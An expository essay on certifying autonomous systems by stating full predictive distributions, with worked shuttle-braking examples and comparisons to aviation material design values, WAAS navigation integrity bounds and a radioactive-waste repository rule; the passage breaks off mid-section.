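# Certifying predictive distributions for autonomous systems, and separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

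## What does a single performance figure leave out?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, a drone, a delivery robot, or a language model that carries out tasks for a user. Before such a system goes into use, a certifier (a regulator or an independent body) may have to decide whether its maker's claims about it hold. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the definition of certification in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Attestation means issuing a statement that the product has been shown to meet specified requirements. According to a note in the standard, reproduced in Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation*, this statement conveys an assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.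 The standard calls a maker's attestation of its own product a declaration.

Certification therefore needs a testable requirement, and performance requirements are usually stated as a number. A point claim describes performance with one number, such as an average or a success rate. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, claims that over 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reports its own figure of 68% fewer crashes per mile across four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

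A predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome before the outcome is observed. A point claim might give a robot's average delivery time as twenty minutes, while a predictive distribution gives a probability for every range of times, including the range above an hour. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes falls, so 5% of deliveries take less time than the 5% quantile, and the 50% quantile is the median. The tails are the two ends of the distribution, where outcomes are rare and far from typical, and for safety one tail usually matters much more than the other. Anyone who has the whole distribution can calculate the average, any quantile, or the probability of any event, but the average alone is not enough to recover the distribution.

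Machine-learning researchers draw a similar contrast for individual models. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, distinguishes models that output a probability distribution over answers from classifiers that output one answer, a "point prediction". A manufacturer's distribution covers what the whole vehicle or program might do in use, so a system can have one even if its internal models output no probabilities.

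### Six cars with the same success rate

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) describes six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, with the same expected validity of 62.5%, where validity is a score for how well and how safely a journey goes. Journeys vary in how winding the road is and how foggy the air is. A logistic curve (a simple formula that turns a feature into a probability) predicts car A's performance quite well from the winding alone, and car B's from the fog alone. For C and D, the formula needs both features. The failures of E and F follow no simple function of the two features, and may follow no pattern at all.

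A dispatcher assigning a day's journeys can check the map for car A and the weather report for car B, and turn down journeys that are likely to go badly. Those she accepts will go well much more often than 62.5% of the time. She has no useful information for predicting when E or F will fail, so each journey she accepts for them has roughly the overall failure rate, and she can reduce failures only by accepting fewer journeys. Cars A and B are therefore safer to deploy, although they drive no better on average.

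Zhou and colleagues describe this as the difference between a system that is probably valid, because it does well on average, and one that is predictably valid, because someone can tell in advance where it will do well. For safety, their principle is to deploy a system only under operating conditions where it is predictably safe. Operating conditions are the weather, place, traffic, users and tasks for which a claim is meant to hold. They don't treat predictability as a merit in itself, since a system that always fails is also predictable.

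The cars are invented, but real systems show the same thing. *Not a Number* (Burnell et al., 2022) analysed Animal-AI, a competition in which programs had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Agents with the same average performance could show very different patterns from one task to the next. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the preprint of the six-cars paper, compares several methods of forecasting whether a given agent would succeed at a given task. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Forecasting from the overall success rate of all agents scored 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and a model that also had three facts about the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, scored 0.154. One entrant, Sparklemotion, was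 more accurate than another, Juohmaru, but much harder to predict. Which is better to use depends on whether the user can decline tasks.

A system can decline tasks it is likely to fail without losing many correct answers. In a second case from the preprint, researchers trained a small model to predict where versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, would fail at reformatting data. Rejecting the tasks that the small model gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

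An average also depends on which cases go into it. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and about lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. The same program's accuracy would be much higher on a test set of only light-skinned faces. Two such tests differ in their condition mix, meaning how often each of the stated operating conditions occurs.

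The robotaxi figures also pool results from different cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction in crashes IIHS found ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. By Waymo's own count, 92 million of the 271 million miles were driven in Phoenix, 82 million in San Francisco and 21 million in Austin. Dividing the same total differently among the cities would probably change the pooled percentages, and a fifth city deciding whether to admit the cars cannot tell from the 68% figure which of the four it most resembles.

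A language model can also succeed at a request on one try and fail at the same request on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. If a model with a 97% success rate erred purely at random, it would get all sixteen answers right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). If all its errors fell on the same 3% of families, it would get all sixteen right for 97% of families. The measured 85.8% lies between the two, so the errors are partly scattered and partly concentrated in certain families, but the proportions can't be calculated from the single-try score.

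Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about agents, meaning language models that take actions such as editing files. They score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate over repeated runs, and then average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, even though both have a 50% success rate. A success rate also counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file, which is a reason to describe how bad outcomes are as well as whether they count as failures.

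### A shuttle that stops three metres short

Suppose an automated shuttle brakes for an obstacle, and the outcome is the gap left once it has stopped. The manufacturer claims a single figure, an average gap of 3.0 m. On a dry road, the gap follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 4 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and about two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean. On a wet road, the distribution is also normal, but the mean is 2 m and the standard deviation is 1 m. Half the runs are on wet roads and half on dry, so the overall average is 3.0 m.

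A gap of zero or less means contact with the obstacle. On a wet road, the mean gap is two standard deviations above zero, so under a normal distribution about 2.3% of runs end in contact. On a dry road, the mean is eight standard deviations above zero, and the chance of contact is negligible. Practically all contacts therefore happen on wet roads, and the overall contact rate is the fraction of runs on wet roads multiplied by 2.3%.

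| Condition mix | Average gap | 5% quantile of the gap | Runs that end in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry runs only | 4.0 m | 3.2 m | practically none |
| Half the runs wet | 3.0 m | 0.7 m | about 1.1% |
| 80% of the runs wet | 2.4 m | 0.5 m | about 1.8% |
| Wet runs only | 2.0 m | 0.4 m | about 2.3% |

A reader can't recover any of this from "3.0 m on average". With half the runs wet, only about one run in eleven ends within 25 cm of that average, because most stops are either dry with a large gap or wet with a small one. The average also doesn't determine the risk of a collision. If a shuttle's gaps followed a single normal distribution with the same 3.0 m average, it would touch the obstacle about once in a billion stops with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and about once in fifteen with a standard deviation of 2 m.

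Publishing the contact rate instead of the average gap would be an improvement, but 1.1% is also a point claim and holds for only one mix of conditions. If an operator moves the shuttle from a town where half the runs are wet to one where 80% are, contacts rise by about 60% even though the vehicle is unchanged. A passenger who boards in the rain faces a 2.3% chance of contact in either town. As with car B, one feature that the operator can check before departure, in this case whether the run will be wet, predicts nearly all of the risk. Keeping the shuttle in the depot on wet days would avoid practically every contact. All these figures assume that the two stated distributions are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match observed frequencies.

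Someone who knows that the road is wet still has two reasons to be unsure of the next gap. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that would remain if the outcome probabilities were known exactly. For the shuttle on a wet road, the gap varies from stop to stop with a standard deviation of 1 m. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities. For example, a manufacturer with only ten wet test stops cannot be sure whether the mean gap on a wet road is 2 m or 1.5 m.

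That half metre matters a great deal, because with a mean of 1.5 m the contact rate on wet runs would be 6.7%. More test stops would reduce the uncertainty about the mean, but not the scatter of individual stops. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how well users can anticipate a system, notes that someone who had watched an unlimited number of a system's decisions would have no epistemic uncertainty left, but still couldn't predict a system that decided completely at random. The uncertainty about the slightly raised crash rate in Austin is fairly clearly epistemic, because there were too few miles to establish the rate. Other cases are less clear, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen model and features.

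### When one number is enough

Burnell and colleagues criticise aggregate figures but grant that they inform "at a glance" and make systems easy to compare. For some decisions, the average is enough. Suppose the shuttle's operator is budgeting for electricity over 10,000 runs. Because the bill is proportional to the energy used, the expected bill is the average energy per run times the number of runs times the price, however much single runs vary. The average is not enough for the stopping gap, because a stop five metres short does not make up for one that ends in contact.

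A single probability can also be enough. Suppose a site owner will admit the shuttle if fewer than 2% of its stops end in contact, and half the runs on that site are wet and will stay so. If the contact rate for that mix is 1.1%, the owner can admit the shuttle without knowing more. The point claim is enough here because the decision is fixed, it depends on one quantity, and that quantity is known for the mix that will actually occur.

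A certifier's task is seldom that simple, because one approval may cover many operators who run routes in different weather and worry about different outcomes. A second site owner might care less about contact than about shuttles that halt more than 4.5 m short and block the junction behind them. When half the runs are wet, about 8% of stops fall in this opposite tail, nearly all of them on dry roads. This owner would want to restrict the shuttle in dry weather, when the first owner has nothing to fear, and could not have learned that from either the 3.0 m or the 1.1% figure.

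## What would a manufacturer have to state?

Both site owners could have used the same document if it had given the probability of each stopping gap, separately for wet and dry roads. A certifier can test such a document only if the manufacturer specifies several things that "3.0 m on average" leaves out.

The manufacturer would have to define the outcome, written *y*, so that two test teams record the same value for the same event. This is hard for the shuttle because a run in which it never brakes has no stopping gap, so testers who record only stopping gaps would drop the worst failures from the data. The manufacturer could test with a foam obstacle, count an overrun as a negative gap, and enter −5 m whenever the shuttle drives straight on. Tests of language models also have missing values, because an automatic checker sometimes returns no verdict. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj,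 Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on certifying teams of language-model agents, excludes such cases from the total, since counting them as successes would inflate the reliability estimate and counting them as failures would lower it. Excluding them is safe only if the checker doesn't fail mostly on the hard cases.

A probability also needs a unit of exposure, such as a stop, an hour, a mile or a conversation. The shuttle's 2.3% chance of contact per wet stop becomes about 11% for a wet journey with five stops, if the stops are independent. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that counts a three-turn conversation as safe only if all three answers are safe. A chatbot whose answers are each independently safe 99% of the time would pass in 97% of conversations.

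The manufacturer would also have to state the operating conditions. For vehicles, engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. The definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers restrictions on environment, place and time of day, as well as features of the traffic and the road. According to *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), a formal definition gives developers and safety assessors a set of parameters that they can evaluate systematically. A manufacturer who states distributions also has to divide the domain into narrower sets of conditions, because a single curve for "wet" that covered both drizzle and standing water would hide the differences between them.

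### From separate conditions to an overall distribution

For each condition *x*, the manufacturer states *F*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the outcome is *y* or less under that condition. For the shuttle, *F*(0 | wet) is the 2.3% chance of contact, and *F*(0 | dry) is practically zero. The condition mix supplies a weight *w*(*x*) for each condition, and the weights add up to 1. The overall distribution is then the weighted sum

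*F*(*y*) = Σ *w*(*x*) *F*(*y* | *x*)

With half the stops wet, *F*(0) is again about 1.1%. An operator with a different mix can change the weights without running new tests, provided the separate curves still hold. Quantiles cannot be combined this way. The 5% quantiles for dry and wet roads are 3.2 m and 0.4 m, which average 1.8 m, but the 5% quantile of the mixture is 0.7 m.

In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of sum to calculate how often an autonomous system's cost exceeds a limit. They estimate the weights from a data set and leave the designer to make sure the data set represents real use. If it doesn't, the overall figure will be wrong even when every separate curve is right.

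The manufacturer must also state how uncertain the curves themselves are, which version of the system they describe, and which events void the claim. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate for language-model agents as a bound together with its assumptions and scope. The scope consists of the task distribution, the model versions and how the agents are connected, and the certificate does not apply outside it.

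Their experiments suggest why the version matters. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed its work to another. When both were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap significantly. An upgrade can therefore change how often a reviewing agent misses a writing agent's mistakes, even if the new model is as accurate as the old one.

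### Estimates that the system makes while running

Many autonomous systems produce probabilities while they run. A car's forecasting module may output a distribution over the paths a nearby vehicle could take, and a camera-based detector may attach a confidence score to each object it reports. Each of these estimates concerns one quantity at one moment, and the system uses them to decide what to do. The distribution that the manufacturer states before deployment concerns what the whole system ends up doing.

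Good run-time estimates of uncertainty do not guarantee good behaviour, because the result depends on how the rest of the system uses them. Deglurkar and colleagues fed the same measure of forecasting uncertainty into two planners, using driving data from Boston and Singapore. When uncertainty rose, one planner kept further away from the other vehicle, while the other gave priority to staying in its lane. They scored each planner on how much closer the car came to other road users than it would have if it had known their future paths, so a lower score is safer. The planner that kept its distance averaged 0.004. The lane-keeping planner averaged 0.078, much worse than the 0.005 scored by a planner that ignored uncertainty.

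A well-designed system can also tolerate poor estimates. The same paper studies a system that uses cameras on a Boeing aircraft to detect runway incursions, meaning vehicles or other objects on the runway. A detector scored each possible object, and a tracker used the scores to determine whether the object was real. The simplest tracker used each score directly, and its chance of a large error rose most sharply as the detector's calibration worsened. Two others, which used the mean and variance of recent scores, were less sensitive. Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that checking a module's calibration in isolation is insufficient. The runway data came from only 12 landing scenarios, and the analysis treats each decision as a single pass, so it omits how a vehicle's movements change its later sensor inputs.

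A system built from calibrated modules can itself be miscalibrated. In *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, Baral (2026) simulated a robot that had to cross the path of a moving obstacle. One module estimated the obstacle's position with a standard deviation of 0.30 m, and another estimated its velocity with a standard deviation of 0.20 m/s. The error in the obstacle's predicted position three seconds ahead is the current position error plus three times the velocity error. If these two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(0.30² + 0.60²), or 0.67 m. With a correlation of +0.9, it is 0.88 m, and with −0.9, it is 0.35 m. The robot's 95% intervals, calculated as if the errors were independent, contained 86.46% of outcomes under the positive correlation and 99.98% under the negative one, a difference that tests of each module alone would not have revealed.

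Ignoring the positive correlation raised collisions from 8.7 to 39.7 per 10,000 trials, but ignoring the negative correlation lowered them from 164 to 1.7. The robot went ahead whenever it predicted a collision risk below 5%, and accounting for the negative correlation allowed it to go ahead more often. Better calibration then made the robot faster but much less safe, because the 5% limit was too generous. This was a simulation of two modules with normally distributed errors, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how common such correlations are in real robots.

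Testing the complete system avoids the problem of combining module results, because the measured outcomes already include any correlations between modules. A manufacturer who has only component tests can promise far less. Suppose a task succeeds only if all four of its stages succeed, and each stage succeeds 75% of the time. The task succeeds 32% of the time if the stages are independent, but the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75% depending on how they are correlated.

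### Curves, quantiles, bounds and boxes

A manufacturer can state the distribution for a condition in several forms. Suppose 300 wet test stops gave an average gap of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, and the gaps follow a normal distribution.

| Form of claim | Statement about wet stops | What it implies about contact |
|---|---|---|
| Full curve | Normal, mean 2 m, standard deviation 1 m | 2.3% |
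| Three quantiles | 5% of gaps are below 0.4 m, half below 2.0 m, 95% below 3.6 m | Somewhere from 0% to 5% |
| Tolerance bound | At least 95% of gaps exceed 0.2 m, with 95% confidence | At most 5%, with the same confidence |
| Probability box | Normal, mean 1.8 to 2.2 m, standard deviation 0.9 to 1.1 m | 0.7% to 5.1% |

The full curve would look the same whether it came from ten stops or ten thousand. The quantiles are easier to read and check, but they don't show how the lowest 5% of gaps, where contact happens, are spread.

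A tolerance bound is a limit that a stated share of outcomes will meet, with a stated statistical confidence. A confidence of 95% means that if the manufacturer repeated the whole test programme many times and recalculated the bound each time, the bound would hold in 95% of the repetitions. Aircraft makers already state the strength of materials this way. The bound here is 0.2 m, which is stricter than the fitted curve's 5% quantile of 0.4 m because it takes account of the number of tests. However, it covers only one point of the distribution.

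A probability box consists of an upper and a lower curve that enclose the unknown cumulative distribution function. The slope of the curves represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the distance between them represents epistemic uncertainty. More tests bring the curves closer together but don't make them steeper.

Using the box instead of the single curve can change a decision. The single curve's figure of 1.1% for the half-wet mix was low enough for the site owner with the 2% limit. The box gives a range of 0.4% to 2.5% for the same mix, so the tests have not yet shown whether the true figure is within that limit.

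The box in the table is fairly narrow because it assumes a normal distribution. Without that assumption, knowing that the mean is exactly 2 m and the standard deviation exactly 1 m would show only that at most 20% of wet stops end in contact. The general limit on the probability of a result at least *k* standard deviations below the mean is 1/(1 + *k*²), and here *k* is 2. A certifier should therefore ask for the reasons behind the assumed shape as well as the curves.

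### Probabilistic requirements in practice

Engineers already write requirements that contain probabilities. FRET, a NASA tool, lets them write requirements in restricted English and translates these into formal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell et al., 2025) adds a field for probability to FRET and tests the tool on 21 requirements from the aerospace company RTX. These concern a system that interprets sensor data while an aircraft taxis, takes off and lands. One requires that whenever a runway incursion occurs in auto-takeoff mode, the sensor-selection component detect it at the next time point with a probability above 0.99.

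That sentence specifies the component, the operating mode, the triggering condition, the outcome and the time limit. Mavridou and colleagues apply the probability only to the detection, given that an incursion has occurred. Otherwise, a detector that missed every incursion could still score well. If incursions happened in one take-off in a thousand, it would satisfy "if there is an incursion, detect it" in 99.9% of take-offs, because those would have nothing to detect. A certifier has the same reason to ask for the shuttle's wet-road distribution as well as the overall one.

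Mistakes are also easy to make in ordinary English. The English version of another RTX requirement gives the required probability as greater than "0.99%", while the formal version has 0.9999. RTX checked the requirements against a probabilistic model of its system, so the results are only as accurate as the probabilities in that model.

Lumos does a similar job for language models. It is a programming language in which the user describes how to draw random test prompts, including the weight of each kind, so the program specifies the mix of conditions. Lumos then runs the tests and calculates a confidence interval for the success rate. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test whether Qwen2-VL, a small model that interprets images, could tell that a right turn was possible in simulated driving scenes where the road was clear. With 200 samples per test, the 95% confidence interval for the model's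 probability of answering correctly was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in hard rain. They present this as a critical safety risk, although the error here is refusing a safe turn, which is less dangerous than driving into an obstacle.

These tools bound a probability and do not state a distribution. The RTX requirement does not limit how late the remaining 1% of detections may come, or require that they come at all. An engineer could write several such requirements, each with its own time limit and probability, to give points on a lower bound for the cumulative distribution of detection time. Lumos can also work with scores between 0 and 1, but it then bounds their average, so the result is still an interval around a single number.

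### A specimen claim for the shuttle

A complete claim for the imaginary shuttle could fit in a short table. The ranges assume 300 test stops on wet roads and 300 on dry ones.

| Part of the claim | What the manufacturer states |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Distance in metres from the front bumper to a foam obstacle once the shuttle has stopped. An overrun counts as a negative distance, and a run without braking as −5 m. Zero or less is contact. |
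| Unit of exposure | One approach to a stationary obstacle |
| Operating conditions | Paved site roads in daylight, above freezing, at up to 20 km/h. The surface is either dry or wet, without standing water. |
| Condition mix | Half of the approaches on wet roads, with a permitted range of 40% to 60% |
| Distribution for each condition | Wet: normal, mean 2.0 m, standard deviation 1.0 m. Dry: normal, mean 4.0 m, standard deviation 0.5 m. |
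| Uncertainty about the distributions | Wet: mean 1.8 to 2.2 m, standard deviation 0.9 to 1.1 m. Dry: mean 3.9 to 4.1 m, standard deviation 0.45 to 0.55 m. All four ranges hold together with at least 95% confidence, if the distributions are normal. |
| System version | Software release 4.2, with the listed sensors, brakes and tyres |
| Events that void the claim | Any change to the software, sensors, brakes or tyres, or any use outside the operating conditions. A wet share outside 40% to 60% voids the overall figures but not the separate distributions. |

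An operator can calculate from this that between 0.7% and 5.1% of wet approaches will end in contact. Over the permitted range of mixes, between 0.3% and 3.1% of all approaches will end in contact.

The claim is also specific enough for a certifier to refute. Even under the least favourable wet-road curve in the box, a gap of −5 m should occur about once in three billion approaches. If the shuttle drove on without braking in a single test, the certifier would have to reject the stated curves, and the manufacturer would need to add a separate probability of this failure.

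## Do regulators already certify distributions?

No vehicle regulator asks for a document like the shuttle's, but aviation regulators have for decades required claims with some of the same parts, and they have had to work out how to check those claims.

### The strength that 99% of the metal exceeds

Pieces of the same alloy break under slightly different loads, and about half are weaker than average, so aircraft designers calculate with a lower strength, called a design value. *Material strength properties and material design values* (eCFR, 1964), section 25.613 of the US federal aviation regulations, sets the rule for large aircraft. If a load passes through a single member whose failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, the rule requires "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" that the material is at least as strong as the design value. In a redundant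 structure, where other members can safely take over the load, the required probability drops to 90%, still with 95% confidence.

Many of these values come from a handbook covering more than 400 material specifications. The research organisation Battelle calculates them from producers' test data, as its *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024) explains. The B-basis value is T90, the 95% lower confidence limit on the 10th percentile of strength. The A-basis value is either T99, which is the same limit on the 1st percentile, or the minimum strength in the material's specification, whichever is lower. The specification minimum is presumably included because a supplier may deliver any metal that meets the specification.

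The two percentages in the rule measure different things. Suppose an alloy's strength follows a normal distribution, and tests give an average of 500 megapascals (MPa) with a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The limits then depend on the number of tests.

| Pieces tested | T99 | T90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 420 MPa | 453 MPa |
| 30 | 439 MPa | 464 MPa |
| 100 | 446 MPa | 469 MPa |
| Unlimited | 453 MPa | 474 MPa |

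With more tests, T99 rises towards 453 MPa, the strength that 99% of pieces exceed. It can't rise further, because knowing the distribution better doesn't remove the weak pieces. Raising the 453 MPa itself would take a stronger or more uniform alloy. If the standard deviation were 40 MPa, it would be only 407 MPa. The 99% therefore describes variation between pieces, which is aleatoric, and the 95% describes how well the tests have measured that variation, which is epistemic.

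The regulator fixes the probability and confidence levels but not the statistical method used to meet them. According to *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, manufacturers once had to use the A and B values in military handbooks unless the agency approved another approach. A revision in the early 1990s replaced that requirement with these levels. The guidance calls for test specimens from normal production, and for design values that allow for extremes of temperature and moisture where these matter. Its example is a control surface heated by direct sunlight and by radiation from a black runway.

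A manufacturer may also use a higher design value after testing a specimen of each item, a procedure called premium selection. Testing turns variation across the population into something the manufacturer can learn about each part.

The 99% level would be inadequate on its own, since one piece in a hundred could be weaker than the design value. Other rules add margin, including Section 25.303, which generally requires a factor of safety of 1.5 on the largest loads expected in service. A slightly weak piece therefore does not by itself cause a crash.

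The shuttle has no such margin. Applying the T99 calculation to its 300 wet test stops gives a gap of −0.5 m, so the manufacturer could assert with 95% confidence only that 99% of wet stops end no more than half a metre past the point of contact. Braking half a metre earlier would bring that limit to zero, but up to 1% of wet stops could still end in contact. A certifier who adopted the aircraft rule without its factor of safety would leave out the stronger of the rule's two protections.

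### A bound that the receiver calculates in flight

A satellite-navigation receiver estimates its position by measuring distances to several satellites. Each measurement contains errors from the satellite's clock and orbit, the atmosphere and reflected signals. The FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) uses ground stations at precisely surveyed points to estimate these errors, then broadcasts corrections and error bounds to aircraft over North America.

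From this information the receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that its position error should exceed only with a very small probability. The *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) describes how the receiver compares this distance with an alert limit for the planned manoeuvre. For an approach guided down to 200 feet above the runway, the vertical limit is 35 m. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the receiver alerts the pilot that this type of approach is not available.

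Integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds the protection level over a stated period. The dangerous event, called hazardously misleading information, occurs when the error stays outside the protection level for longer than the time allowed for an alert (about six seconds) without a warning to the pilot. The standard requires the probability to be below 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) per 150-second approach.

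The usual calculation assumes that each satellite's error follows a normal distribution centred on zero, independently of the others. If σᵢ is the standard deviation for satellite *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the vertical position error caused by one metre of error in the distance to that satellite, then

protection level = *K* × √(Σ *s*ᵢ² σᵢ²)

The multiplier *K* comes from the permitted integrity risk. For a risk of 10⁻⁷, *K* is 5.33, because a normally distributed error has about that probability of lying more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero.

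*Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) gives an example with eight satellites in view, where the square root is 6.25 m and the vertical protection level is 33.3 m. If the receiver loses one satellite low on the horizon, the position depends more on the remaining measurements and the protection level rises to 48.6 m. The aircraft could then no longer use an approach with a 35 m limit, but could still use one with a 50 m limit. In effect, the receiver produces a new distribution for each set of satellites, much as the shuttle's maker states one for wet roads and another for dry.

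The same example shows how a test of the whole system can miss a fault. If the receiver uses all eight satellites, a 25 m error in the distance to one of them moves the calculated height by only about 4 m, well within the 33.3 m protection level. Without the low satellite, the same error moves the height by 50 m. This exceeds the 48.6 m protection level, but the receiver would still accept the approach with the 50 m limit. Walter and colleagues put similar faults into 3,724 simulated satellite arrangements. The errors all stayed within their bounds when the receiver used every satellite, but were plainly unsafe when it used certain subsets. They recommend checking the separate distance measurements as well as the final position. For the shuttle, that would mean testing its sensors as well as the whole vehicle's braking, in case a fault has little effect on the test track but a large one elsewhere.

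### Choosing a distribution that is wrong in the safe direction

Real navigation errors don't follow a normal distribution in the tails. Walter and colleagues illustrate one reason with 3,000 simulated errors, of which 2,900 have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 have a standard deviation of 2. Near the centre, the mixture looks normal. A normal distribution fitted to all the data has a standard deviation of 1.05, which multiplied by 5.33 gives a bound of 5.6. The true probability of exceeding 5.6 is about 1.7 in 10,000, or 1,700 times the permitted 10⁻⁷.

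To avoid this, engineers replace the real distribution with a simpler one that puts at least as much probability in each tail, a method called overbounding. In the example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 is safe because neither group of errors is more spread out than that. Its bound is 10.7, slightly wider than the 9.3 that the exact mixture would give, but a receiver can compute it with one multiplication.

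Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, set out the condition using cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value at or below *x*. If *F* describes the real error and *G* the overbound, then

*F*(*x*) ≤ *G*(*x*) for *x* < 0, and *F*(*x*) ≥ *G*(*x*) for *x* ≥ 0

The safety argument has three stages. Engineers first identify the sources of error and characterise their distributions, then find a simple overbound for each, and finally prove that the bounds on the individual distance errors produce a valid bound on the position error. This follows because the position error is a weighted sum of the distance errors. If the distance errors are independent, and their distributions are symmetric with a single peak at zero, the sum of the overbounds also overbounds the sum of the real errors.

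Real errors often break these conditions, and methods with weaker assumptions give wider bounds. Maliet and colleagues drop the requirements of symmetry and a single peak, and instead multiply the protection level by a correction factor, which is 1.26 for 20 independent sources of error and a *K* of 5. However wide a normal overbound is, its tails become very thin, so a heavier real tail will eventually exceed them. In practice, engineers require the overbound to hold only out to a point beyond the one that matters for the specified integrity risk.

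The choice of overbounding method can greatly change the protection level. In *Principal Gaussian Overbound*, Yan reports a method that cut the average vertical protection level by more than 78% on urban data compared with an established alternative. Both methods are meant to be safe, but an operator using the looser one would have to reject far more manoeuvres. As with aircraft metal, the rules don't settle which method to use. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* notes that the receiver standard does not mention any overbounding approach.

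### One in ten million, on every approach

Walter and colleagues explain that the limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach applies to each individual approach, even at the worst time and place for which the service is claimed to be available. The panel of experts that the FAA formed to assess WAAS rejected reading the limit as an average over all approaches, safe and risky together. Good satellite coverage at one airport therefore cannot make up for poor coverage at another.

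Only one aircraft can be at a given place at a given moment, and it has a single error. The panel therefore imagined a large group of users under essentially identical conditions and applied the limit to the fraction whose error would exceed the protection level. It allowed averaging over a dangerous condition only if the condition is both rare and random, so that nobody could predict it, observe it or run into it repeatedly. Storms in the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, are certain to happen, so the limit must hold during a storm. But the moment a storm begins is rare and unpredictable, so the designers may factor in its low probability for the short time before the system detects the storm.

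Rain is common and easy to observe, so under the panel's principle the shuttle's maker could not average a 2.3% contact rate on wet roads with almost zero on dry ones and present 1.1% as the risk. The site owner would have to apply the 2% limit to wet runs separately, and the shuttle would fail.

Testing alone can't establish a probability of 10⁻⁷. At the permitted rate, one receiver would fail on average once in ten million 150-second approaches, or 47.5 years of continuous flying. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the real distribution to this level. The panel instead relied on physical knowledge, simulation, and data from the worst conditions it could find, such as the most active years of the 11-year solar cycle. It also required threat models, which describe the nature, size and likelihood of each event that could produce a misleading position. Experts then had to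 agree that the assumed tail was reasonable, so the certified number is based partly on measurement and partly on judgement about physics.

The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) lists no case of hazardously misleading information since public service began in August 2000. But even if failures occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the average wait for one at a single site would be 47.5 years, longer than the 25 years of service so far. The FAA monitors dozens of sites, but their records are not independent because they share satellites and space weather.

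In the last quarter of 2025, the protection level at the moment of each site's largest error was at least 2.968 times that error, so even the closest case reached only about a third of the bound. If the distribution behind the bound were calibrated, the largest error in a quarter, treated as about 53,000 independent approach-length periods, would typically reach four fifths of the bound. By that rough measure, the stated distribution is much too wide for ordinary days. The extra width is deliberate. According to Walter and colleagues, the broadcast error bounds are about three times their normal fault-free size to allow for faults that the system can't detect.

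WAAS would therefore fail a certification test of calibration but pass a test of whether its bounds are wide enough. Its approach suits a safety limit, where only one kind of mistake is dangerous. It would suit the second shuttle operator poorly, because she needs to know how often the vehicle will stop too far away and block the junction.

### A repository judged on its curve

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has gone further and asked for the curves themselves. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico is an underground repository for waste containing transuranic elements, which are heavier than uranium. The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) explains that the Department of Energy had to demonstrate compliance with regulatory standards to dispose of waste there. The EPA's containment rule limits releases of radioactive material over 10,000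 years. The chance of exceeding a specified quantity must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity must be less than 1 in 1,000.

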